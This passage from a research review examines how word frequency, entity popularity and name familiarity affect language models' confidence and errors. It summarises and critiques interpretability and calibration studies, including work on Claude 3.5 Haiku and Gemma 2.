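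Dividing out the commonness of words can raise or lower accuracy. When Holtzman and colleagues tried it on the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions, OpenBookQA, but fell from 74% to 63% on another, ARC Easy. The commonness of words evidently carried useful information in the second set.

Competition between wordings has since become a minor problem in multiple-choice tests. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that synonyms cannot change a model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, "puddle" would still be behind even if the remaining 10% all belonged to its synonyms. When the team listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples,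 synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the choices of instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests. This limit does not cover a preference for common words among the listed options, or open questions, where a model can use any wording.

### Films, songs and basketball players

In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models open questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, and in which city a basketball player was born. They posted the study in May 2025 with three models and later extended it to six: ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. All six date from 2023 or 2024, and current models answer such questions much better.

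The team measured the popularity of the entity in the question and of the answer by counting the Wikipedia language editions with a page on each. They also measured how often the two appear together in Wikipedia articles.

These measures tend to rise together. A famous film usually has a famous director, and many articles mention them together. An ordinary correlation between confidence and the director's popularity may therefore reflect the film's fame, so the revised study uses partial correlations. For each pair, such as answer popularity and confidence, the researchers convert the values to ranks, predict both sets of ranks from the other two popularity measures, and correlate what the predictions leave unexplained.

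In the first version, the correct director's popularity correlated with accuracy at between 0.07 and 0.30. The revision held the film's popularity and co-occurrence constant, and the correlation fell to between −0.04 and 0 for all six models. The apparent advantage for famous directors came from the fame of their films and from how often articles mention a film and its director together.

When ChatGPT was wrong, it named an entity more popular than the correct one in roughly 40 to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. The five open models did so at similar rates.

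| | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, six models | 21–94% | 12–72% | 4–35% |
| Average confidence, six models | 75–99% | 78–95% | 60–82% |
| Wrong answers more popular than the truth, five open models | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Wrong answers with higher co-occurrence than the truth, five open models | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

A typical wrong answer about a film or song was thus a name that rarely appears in the same article as that film or song. Ni and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralize, learning a frequent answer and then reusing it in similar contexts.

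Confidence in these wrong answers often rose with co-occurrence. For ChatGPT, the partial correlation between the two was 0.499 on films and 0.656 on songs. If many articles that mention a song also mention a particular singer, perhaps because she recorded a cover, the model tends to be more confident when it wrongly names her as the original performer.

The effect did not appear for basketball. Few articles mention both a player and his birthplace (the median was three or four even for correct answers), so there may have been too little variation to detect an effect. Several other partial correlations between popularity measures and confidence were negative, meaning that confidence fell as the measure rose.

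ChatGPT's errors on films also contradict the idea that models fall back on famous names. Its wrong answers had a median popularity of 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the correct directors. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because in their experiments on correcting confidence, the researchers gave a popularity of zero to any name they could not find in Wikidata. If they did the same here, invented or misspelled directors would have lowered the median. Even so, most of the wrong answers were not famous names.

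*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding about co-occurrence with evidence from models' internal processing. The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Their example is the completion that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him.

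Token probability separated correct answers fairly well from wrong answers that did not involve such an association, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For wrong answers driven by an association, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.46 for Mistral, no better than chance. These association-driven errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers.

The sorting may have produced some of this contrast. Blocking the name can change a model's probabilities more when nearly all the probability is on one answer than when it is spread out, so the sorting may select confident errors. Cheang and colleagues also inferred the associations from the models' behavior instead of counting co-occurrence in a corpus.

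### What an unbiased guesser would produce

The 40 to 70% figure would be evidence of a bias toward popular answers only if an unbiased model would produce a lower figure. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of questions and guesses at random, choosing each answer as often as it is correct across the set. Its guesses and the correct answers then have the same distribution, so when they differ, either is equally likely to be the more popular. About 50% of its errors would name something more popular than the correct answer, or slightly less because some answers tie in popularity.

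The answers that models know are mostly popular ones. Suppose 50 of 100 questions have famous answers and 50 have obscure ones, and a model knows 40 of the famous answers and 10 of the obscure ones. It guesses on the other 50 questions, and for simplicity we assume that every guess is wrong. Half of these guesses name famous entities, the same share as among the correct answers to all 100 questions.

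- Forty of the guesses are on questions with obscure answers. Twenty name a famous entity, which is more popular than the truth. The other 20 name an obscure one, which is more popular in about half the cases. That makes 30.
- Ten are on questions with famous answers. Five name another famous entity, and about half of those are more popular than the truth. That makes 2.5.

In total, 32.5 of the 50 errors, or 65%, name something more popular than the correct answer, even though the model guesses famous entities exactly as often as they are the correct answer across the whole set. The answers it doesn't know are mostly obscure. If it guessed obscure entities 80% of the time to reflect this, the figure would return to 50%.

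A model that always gives its most likely answer would have a much higher share of errors that name something more popular than the truth. In the invented basketball league, if a model always answered "Los Angeles", nearly all its errors would name a city more popular than the true birthplace, even if its 8% confidence in that answer was well calibrated.

The benchmark can therefore be anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%, depending on how the model chooses its answers and what it knows. The first version of the study took each model's most probable answer, while the revision describes random sampling for at least some of its experiments. The results for films and songs are near the bottom of that range or below it. The results for basketball are higher, but an unbiased model could match them if it had learned which cities produce many players. The share of popular wrong answers is weak evidence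 that models favor popular answers more than they should, and it provides no information about their confidence.

### Popular and obscure answers at the same confidence

A more direct test compares right and wrong answers that a model gave with similar confidence. If the model overrates popular answers, the wrong ones should be more popular on average than the right ones. An appendix to the revised study has the numbers for the open models. The researchers sorted each model's answers into four groups by confidence and, within each group, subtracted the average popularity of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. These are the averages across models, in language editions:

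| Confidence | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0 | +24 | +28 |
| Second quarter | −3 | +2 | +43 |
| Third quarter | −4 | +4 | +32 |
| Highest quarter | 0 | +13 | +14 |

For basketball, right answers were clearly more popular than wrong ones given with the same confidence. The models were overconfident in general (Llama-3-8B averaged 60% confidence and 13% accuracy), but they should have been more confident in popular cities relative to obscure ones. This is the opposite of the claimed distortion. The song results show the same pattern, but less consistently.

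Films are the exception, but only for some models. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, wrong answers were more popular than right ones in seven of eight comparisons, typically by about ten language editions. This is what one would expect if the models overrated famous directors. For the three Qwen2.5 models, the differences were small and went in both directions.

This comparison has weaknesses. Confidence still varies within each quarter, and only two models contributed to the basketball figures. Ni and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If an obscure town's name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.99 and 0.99, the average is 0.76 but the product is 0.29. Famous names tend to have fewer tokens, so averaging probably raises confidence in obscure answers more than in famous ones. That could explain some of the basketball result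 and some of the overconfidence throughout the study.

In 43 of 45 comparisons in the same appendix, right answers had higher average co-occurrence with the question's entity than wrong answers given with similar confidence. It is therefore reasonable for models to be more confident when co-occurrence is higher, and these models apparently raised their confidence too little. Ni and colleagues can use popularity to correct confidence because popularity carries information that the models' confidence leaves out. But confidence is still least likely to reveal a wrong answer when that answer has high co-occurrence.

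Models can appear much more overconfident on multiple-choice tests. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that as the chosen option became more popular, accuracy fell from 45% to 3% while confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. Accuracy fell partly because they had built many of the questions so that the popular options were wrong.

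### When the prompt fixes the probability

How confident a model should be is hard to determine when it only partly knows the answer to a factual question. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, avoided this problem by using prompts that contain enough information to calculate the correct probability. In one example, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model must complete the sentence with the marble's color. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct probability is just over 50%.

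The model can answer from the numbers alone, so any remaining influence of frequency is an error. Such errors are hard to explain if a frequency prior only fills in for missing knowledge.

The researchers tested 12 models on 165,000 problems of this kind, along with word problems of the same form and a task that involved picking a random whole number from a short interval. Their main score is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so zero is perfect. On the marble problems, a rule that always puts 100% on the more numerous color scores 0.47, and a rule that always gives it 70% scores 0.15. The best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30.

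Instruction-tuned models failed mainly by putting too much probability on one option. Some usually chose the larger number, while others usually chose the color listed first or the color listed second. The names of the colors also affected their choices. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the larger number when the prompt listed white first, but the other color when it listed white second.

To look for a frequency effect, Lovering and colleagues then counted how often each problem's two numbers appear in Dolma and correlated the gap between the counts with the calibration score. On the marble problems, larger gaps went with worse calibration in all eight base models, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. In nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models, larger gaps went with better calibration, most strongly in GPT-4o-mini (−0.61). Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest exception, at +0.57. On the word problems,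 most of the instruction-tuned models showed almost no relationship.

The reversal may have little to do with frequency. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so 1 and 9 probably differ more in frequency than 5 and 6. The correct probabilities are also further apart for 1 and 9, at 10% and 90%, than for 5 and 6, at about 45% and 55%. A model that splits its probability evenly is off by 40 points on 1 and 9 but only 5 on 5 and 6, so its calibration is worse where the frequency gap is larger. A model that puts all its probability on the larger number is off by 10 points and 45 points, so its calibration is better where the gap is larger. The GPT models and Gemma-2-27B, which most often chose the larger number, do have some of the strongest negative correlations. The reported correlations do not control for the ratio of the two numbers, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

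The base models put only 30 to 54% of their probability on the two colors and the rest on other continuations of the sentence. The score counts that remainder as error, although it may show only that the models were not predicting a one-word answer.

Most importantly, the researchers analyzed the frequencies of the numbers in the prompt but not those of the colors, which were the answers. The study shows that models can assign badly wrong probabilities when the right ones are in the prompt, but it is weak evidence that models assign too much probability to common answers.

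*Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that digits in an open training corpus of 22.4 terabytes follow Benford's law, under which 1 is the leading digit of about 30% of numbers and 9 of less than 5%. Models favored small digits in a similar pattern on seven numerical tasks whose correct digits were evenly distributed. This suggests that the bias comes from the corpus, but the evidence is correlational, and it concerns how often models gave each digit, not how confident they were.

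*RepProbe* (2026) finds a weaker relationship in models that count repeated actions in a video, where the footage determines the right answer. Across counts from 1 to 20, the models tended to give numbers with more common names more often, with a correlation of 0.41. They overused salient numbers such as 10, which made up 13.7% of answers. However, in a direct comparison of number-word probabilities, Qwen3-VL ranked "fifteen" highest and Cosmos-Reason2 ranked "eighteen" highest, whatever the true count. Neither word is among the most common number words, so corpus frequency is at best part of the explanation.

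In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" to every simulated coin flip and "4" to every die roll. Benford's law would favor 1, since it predicts that 1 is the most common leading digit. Post-training may have led the models to settle on one acceptable answer for reasons unrelated to how often it appears in text. In Lovering and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models spread their probability much less widely than the base models they came from.

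When a prompt states the probabilities, such preferences may matter only in close cases. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models favored particular words and positions when asked for an exact 50/50 split, but a difference of one percentage point in the request overrode this. GPT-4o's near-certainty about the red marble fits that pattern, since red was ahead by a single marble. Training can reduce the problem. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic mathematical distributions made models better at sampling from distributions they had not been trained on, including ones described in ordinary language.

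## How a familiar name in the question raises confidence

A familiar name in the question may also make a model too confident about a fact it has not learned, such as who Dante's landlord was. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from research on models' internal processing, because confident wrong answers look the same whatever their cause.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model processes individual prompts. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, each usually involved in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable idea,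 such as Texas. The researchers identified which features strengthened or weakened others, then checked the results by changing features in the original model.

One test used Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize. When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it apologized and replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

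1. The conversation format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model toward an apology. They are active by default, whatever the user asks.
2. A name in the question activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned a lot about the person, as it has about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features.
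4. These general features suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.
5. With the apology suppressed, the features that favor naming a sport determine the reply.

The circuit controls whether the model answers, and the team did not measure confidence. But suppressing the apology should also raise the token probabilities of answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that Haiku gives a 90% probability to starting an apology and 10% to naming a sport, including 3% for chess. If the apology is removed and the sports keep the same proportions, chess rises to 30%, even though the model has no more information about Batkin.

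A model that recognizes a person's name has usually learned some facts about them, so suppressing the apology usually does no harm. It can cause an error when the model hasn't learned the particular fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

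None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. For Karpathy, several of the features that were active for Jordan were also active, but more weakly. The researchers then strengthened or suppressed features to test whether the replies changed as their account predicts.

| Question | Usual reply | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
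| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Wrong paper | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refuses |

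Four of the five results fit the account, but strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to name Jordan's sport. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected their examples from those successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows that this kind of error can occur, but not how common it is.

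Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the error a "misfire" that can occur when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. Karpathy is a less extreme case because the model had learned that he works on deep learning, and its answer was a famous paper from that field. Apparently, recognizing his name suppressed the apology, and the answer came from an association with his field. A single error can thus involve both a familiar name in the question and a popular answer.

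### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). Their study covers many more entities than Anthropic's, which used a handful of prompts.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state at one layer as a sum of components called latents. The autoencoder has a very large set of latents to choose from, but its training penalizes it for using more than a few at a time, so a latent often comes to represent one idea. Each latent has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and an activation, which is how much of that direction is present. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the internal state while the model runs:

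new state = old state + strength × direction

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. This measures what the model can recall about an entity, which tends to increase with corpus frequency but isn't a direct measure of it.

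For each latent, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of known names and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones. A latent active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 85 points. To find a latent that worked for all four kinds of entity, they took each latent's lowest score across the four and chose the one with the highest minimum. They repeated the procedure in reverse to find a latent for unknown entities.

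The resulting latents were each active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities. The unknown-entity latent responded to "Michael Joordan", to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and to the film "20 Angry Men". The words in "20 Angry Men" are all common, so the latent was not simply detecting rare words.

The team then steered the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B (2 billion parameters) and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of these questions.

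- Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made it decline almost 100% of the time, for all four kinds of entity.
- Strengthening the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly.
- Altering the model's weights so that nothing could write to the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals by a large amount.

These counts cover only unknown entities. For known ones, the researchers give the example of a famous basketball player about whom the steered model declined to answer. In the opposite direction, Gemma normally refused to answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but invented facts about him when the researchers strengthened the known-entity latent. The steering was strong, about twice the size of the internal state it was added to. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

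The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their latents also affected whether the post-trained model refused. Ferrando and colleagues infer that a model learns to distinguish known from unknown entities in pretraining and that post-training connects this distinction to refusal. Haiku's outputs about Batkin fit this explanation, since it guessed a sport when only continuing text but apologized when answering a user.

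Recognition also affects whether a model retrieves a fact. Some attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, carry an entity's attributes to the place where the model produces its answer. In Gemma, these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent lowered that weight even for known names, and strengthening the known-entity latent raised it. A familiar name may therefore make a model both more willing and better able to answer, in which case some of the extra confidence is justified.

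The study's closest measure of stated confidence was a yes-or-no question asking Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given entity. The model favored "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity latent pushed it slightly further toward "Yes", and steering with the unknown-entity latent made "Yes" less likely for known entities. However, the question was about the entity as a whole, so a model could correctly answer that it knows Dante and still have no information about a particular detail, such as his landlord.

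Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of whether a particular answer would be correct. When an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma answered instead of refusing, one latent separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model began writing. In ordinary text, the same latent was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The model's activations apparently contained some information about its coming errors, but it answered anyway. Wrong answers are probably more common for obscure entities, though, so this latent may partly measure obscurity.

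### Later tests in other models and languages

Studies from 2026 found that many models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but fewer refuse to answer questions about the unfamiliar ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish models. Even in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state) could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. The signal carried over between athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Yet the study recorded only two refusals, both from the 11-billion-parameter model.

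The signal in Bielik gave similar scores to invented people and to real but obscure ones. It was also already at its maximum in the smallest model, while factual reliability changed differently with model size. Recognizing a name is therefore a separate ability from being right about the person.

Some apparent recognition comes from how a name is spelled. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for familiarity probes on models tested in Polish and English. A classifier that used only short letter sequences reached 0.79, more than half the distance between chance and the probes' scores. Steering along the familiarity direction affected refusals in Gemma-4-12B, the only model in the study that refused at all, but the test had only 42 athletes in each condition. The steering was applied at every generated token, so the result shows that the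 direction can cause refusals but not that the model normally uses it that way.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer questions about people. Across all the models tested, refusals were common for little-known people and close to zero for universally known ones. But one group of models refused often, while another never refused and produced a confident biography for anyone. An average over many models can therefore suggest that models in general become more cautious about obscure people when only some of them do.

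In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that a model's refusals were unrelated to how obscure a fact was. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that probably appeared in its training data, and 488 about events after its training. The model refused 147 questions, all about the later events. It never refused a question about an obscure fact, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

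One of the obscure questions asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, and Qwen confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger. A familiar name in the question could produce this kind of error, but the study did not test whether the fame of the awards caused it. Kazei had written 330 of the questions about later events to elicit refusals, and nearly all of that group named a year. The test therefore favored refusals triggered by dates, but that doesn't explain why there were no refusals among the 153 obscure questions.

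Token probabilities helped little in detecting these errors. The average token probability in a reply was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for all other replies, with heavy overlap.

Kazei also tried to turn Qwen's wrong answers into refusals by steering. Most replies then opened like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal state, worked equally well. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. In this model, the steering direction seems to control how a reply begins and to have little effect on the knowledge behind it.

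### Private knowledge and public features

A model could base its confidence on whether it has learned the fact in question, or on features of the question that an outsider could judge equally well, such as the topic, the length or a famous name. Confidence based on such features can be right on average and still be too high for a question about Dante's landlord, because Dante's fame makes the question look easy.

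Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, examined methods that predict a model's errors from its internal state. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a classifier can predict many of its errors just by detecting the topic. To estimate how much the model's own knowledge contributes, they subtracted the performance achievable from information about the question alone. They found that existing methods relied heavily on such shortcuts, which generalized poorly to other sets of questions.

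Kazei made a similar comparison and found that the result depends on the model. On the 784 questions, Qwen's internal state predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than features of the question did. On two other sets of questions, the advantage for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's. Llama's developers had used post-training to teach it to refuse questions that it answered confidently but wrongly, whereas the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such step. This may explain Llama's larger advantage, but the models differ in many other ways.

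### A shared factor in stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence reflected private knowledge, differences in confidence between models should match differences in what they know. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before giving a model each question, they asked it to say yes or no to whether it would be able to answer. One of their six question sets had 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. They removed the passages, which made it a test of general knowledge.

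Some models answer "yes" more often than others. To allow for this, Moran and Whiting assumed that each yes or no comes from an underlying score and that each model has its own cutoff for "yes". On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in these scores. The relative difficulty of the questions was thus largely the same across models, which differed mainly in their cutoffs.

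We would expect some agreement in confidence, because models also tend to get the same questions right. A single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in accuracy on SQuAD. The confidence and accuracy factors correlated at 0.59 across all the questions, but at only 0.23 among questions that divided the models on both measures. Part of this drop occurs because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range.

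The more direct test compares two models on questions that one rates itself able to answer and the other doesn't. If confidence reflects private knowledge, the first model should do better on those questions. On SQuAD, the relationship between confidence and performance was barely above zero (0.037 on a scale from −1 to 1), and it disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy. Mathematics was an exception, but some models had worked out the answer before rating their ability to do so.

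Moran and Whiting also asked individual models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and measured how well the share of "yes" replies predicted their accuracy. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.62. The average of single judgments from all the models predicted Haiku's accuracy better, at 0.75. For GPT-4o, the two figures were close, at 0.73 and 0.75. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the pairwise one. Yes-or-no replies are also coarse and may hide private knowledge that a percentage would reveal.

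The shared factor may plausibly be the fame of the entity in the question. Kandpal and colleagues found that document counts agree closely across corpora, so the same names should be common in different models' training data. Models also tend to be more accurate about famous entities, which could explain why one model's confidence helps predict another's performance.

Moran and Whiting did not test this explanation. They suggest that the confidence factor follows surface cues such as length, vocabulary and apparent complexity. The 19 question features in their analysis include length, readability and question type, but not entity popularity. They used those features to predict whether answers were correct, and on SQuAD the predictions were close to chance.

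The shared factor could also reflect how clear the questions are. Without its passage, a SQuAD question may not identify the event or person it is about, which could lead every model to respond that it can't answer. A proper test would check whether corpus frequency predicts the shared factor among questions that are equally clear and similar in wording.

An entity's fame is unlikely to fully explain a model's stated confidence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models information that conflicted with facts they might have learned. On questions where the models were generally uncertain, lower stated confidence predicted that a model would follow the conflicting information, while the entity's popularity had no statistically significant effect. On questions where they were more certain, confidence and popularity each independently predicted the decision. Stated confidence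 therefore contained some information that popularity did not. But the analysis concerned models' decisions, and confidence had almost no correlation with those decisions when all models and conditions were pooled.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

When a model hasn't been trained to state its confidence, the confidence it states may also leave out private information that it has. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability each model would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

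Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with that probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the gain may come from the fact that the researchers read the trained estimates from a probe on the model's internal state instead of asking for a number.

The trained confidence often followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. Consistency here is how concentrated the probabilities are on one option:

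consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ ln(number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its consistency is about 0.88, but its probability of answering correctly is 1%.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence was much too high on many questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy. On science or medical questions, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency.

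Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from their record. They conclude that the models also learned to detect how concentrated their own answers were, an ability that emerged earlier in training and carried over to new subjects. This second signal could be the private information that Moran and Whiting did not find in stated confidence. To establish that it is private, researchers would need to show that it predicts a model's own consistency better than it predicts another model's.

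This study did not test entity fame either, and many of its questions, including all the arithmetic, are not about a named entity. But its results suggest a limit to this kind of training. If a model consistently gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together, its trained confidence in that answer would probably be high too. On subjects this training did not cover, the model would have little indication that the answer was wrong.

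## Whether overconfidence is greater for famous or obscure entities

In their survey, Badhe and colleagues describe models as generally more overconfident about obscure entities than famous ones. A familiar name can raise a model's confidence, but fame also raises accuracy. If accuracy falls faster than confidence as entities become more obscure, overconfidence grows. The few studies that sort confidence by popularity mostly agree with the survey. However, the answer can change if one looks only at the facts a model has not learned.

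### How both claims can be true

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous subjects and 100 about obscure ones. Half of its answers about the obscure subjects name popular entities, and half name little-known ones.

| Subject of the question | Answer given | Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | All | 100 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Obscure | Popular | 50 | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
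| Obscure | Little-known | 50 | 45% | 20% | 25 points |
| Obscure | All | 100 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The model is more overconfident about obscure subjects than famous ones. Its confidence is 30 points lower for obscure subjects, but its accuracy is 65 points lower, so its overconfidence is 40 points instead of 5. When the subject is obscure, the model is also more overconfident in answers that name popular entities. It is 30 points more confident in these than in answers that name little-known entities, although they are no more accurate. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the entity in the question and the second concerns the entity in the answer.

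The small gap for famous subjects is an average, and it can include large errors on some facts. Suppose the model has learned 80 of the 100 facts about famous subjects and answers all 80 correctly with 92.5% confidence. It answers the 20 it has not learned with 80% confidence but only 25% accuracy. The averages are still 90% confidence and 85% accuracy, but on those 20 facts the model is overconfident by 55 points, compared with 40 points on obscure subjects. A familiar name can therefore cause the worst overconfidence about facts the model has not learned, even though overall overconfidence is greater for obscure subjects because the model has not learned as many of the facts about them.

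### The hard-easy effect

Similarly, people tend to be most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, now called the hard-easy effect, in 1977. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as people notice it, so confidence changes less. This explanation does not depend on human motives such as pride, so the effect could also occur in language models.

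*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered six sets of questions and stated their confidence as a number. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

On easy questions, the models were usually underconfident. They correctly answered 84–99% of reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, but their average confidence was 68–93%. Logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school admission test, were harder for most of them. GPT-4o solved 36% of the puzzles but its confidence was 86%, so it was overconfident by 50 percentage points. GPT-o3 was underconfident by 15 points, solving 97% with 82% confidence. Overconfidence thus depends on how hard the questions are for the particular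 model.

The question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. A typical question describes a person by sex and minimum age, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US government life tables.

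When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the correct probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the correct probability was 92.0%. Between these two margins, confidence rose by only about 0.56 percentage points for each point the correct probability rose. If the relationship is linear, the models switch from overconfidence to underconfidence when the correct probability is about 66%.

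Models differed greatly in how strongly their confidence responded to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew for each point of difficulty, where 0 means confidence fully follows difficulty and 1 means it does not respond at all. Models that reason step by step before answering averaged 0.17, compared with 0.73 for ordinary chat models. The extremes were DeepSeek-R1, at 0.05, and Claude Haiku 3, at almost exactly 1. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, since DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used figures from the life tables in about 71% of their replies. The hard-easy effect persisted when the researchers excluded replies that showed any sign of using those figures.

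The questions in this study vary in difficulty for reasons other than rarity. LifeEval questions get harder as the margin narrows, while the facts they draw on stay the same, and the LSAT puzzles contain everything needed to solve them. Obscurity also makes questions harder, so the effect gives a reason to expect more overconfidence about obscure entities. But a LifeEval prompt states the margin, whereas a model has to detect from its own internal state that it knows little about an entity. Its confidence might respond more or less strongly to obscurity than to a narrow margin.

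### Confidence and accuracy by popularity

Ni and colleagues provide direct evidence that models are more overconfident about less popular subjects. Of the subjects they asked about, films were the most popular, followed by songs and then basketball players. In the first version of their study, all three models' overconfidence was lowest for films, higher for songs and highest for basketball players.

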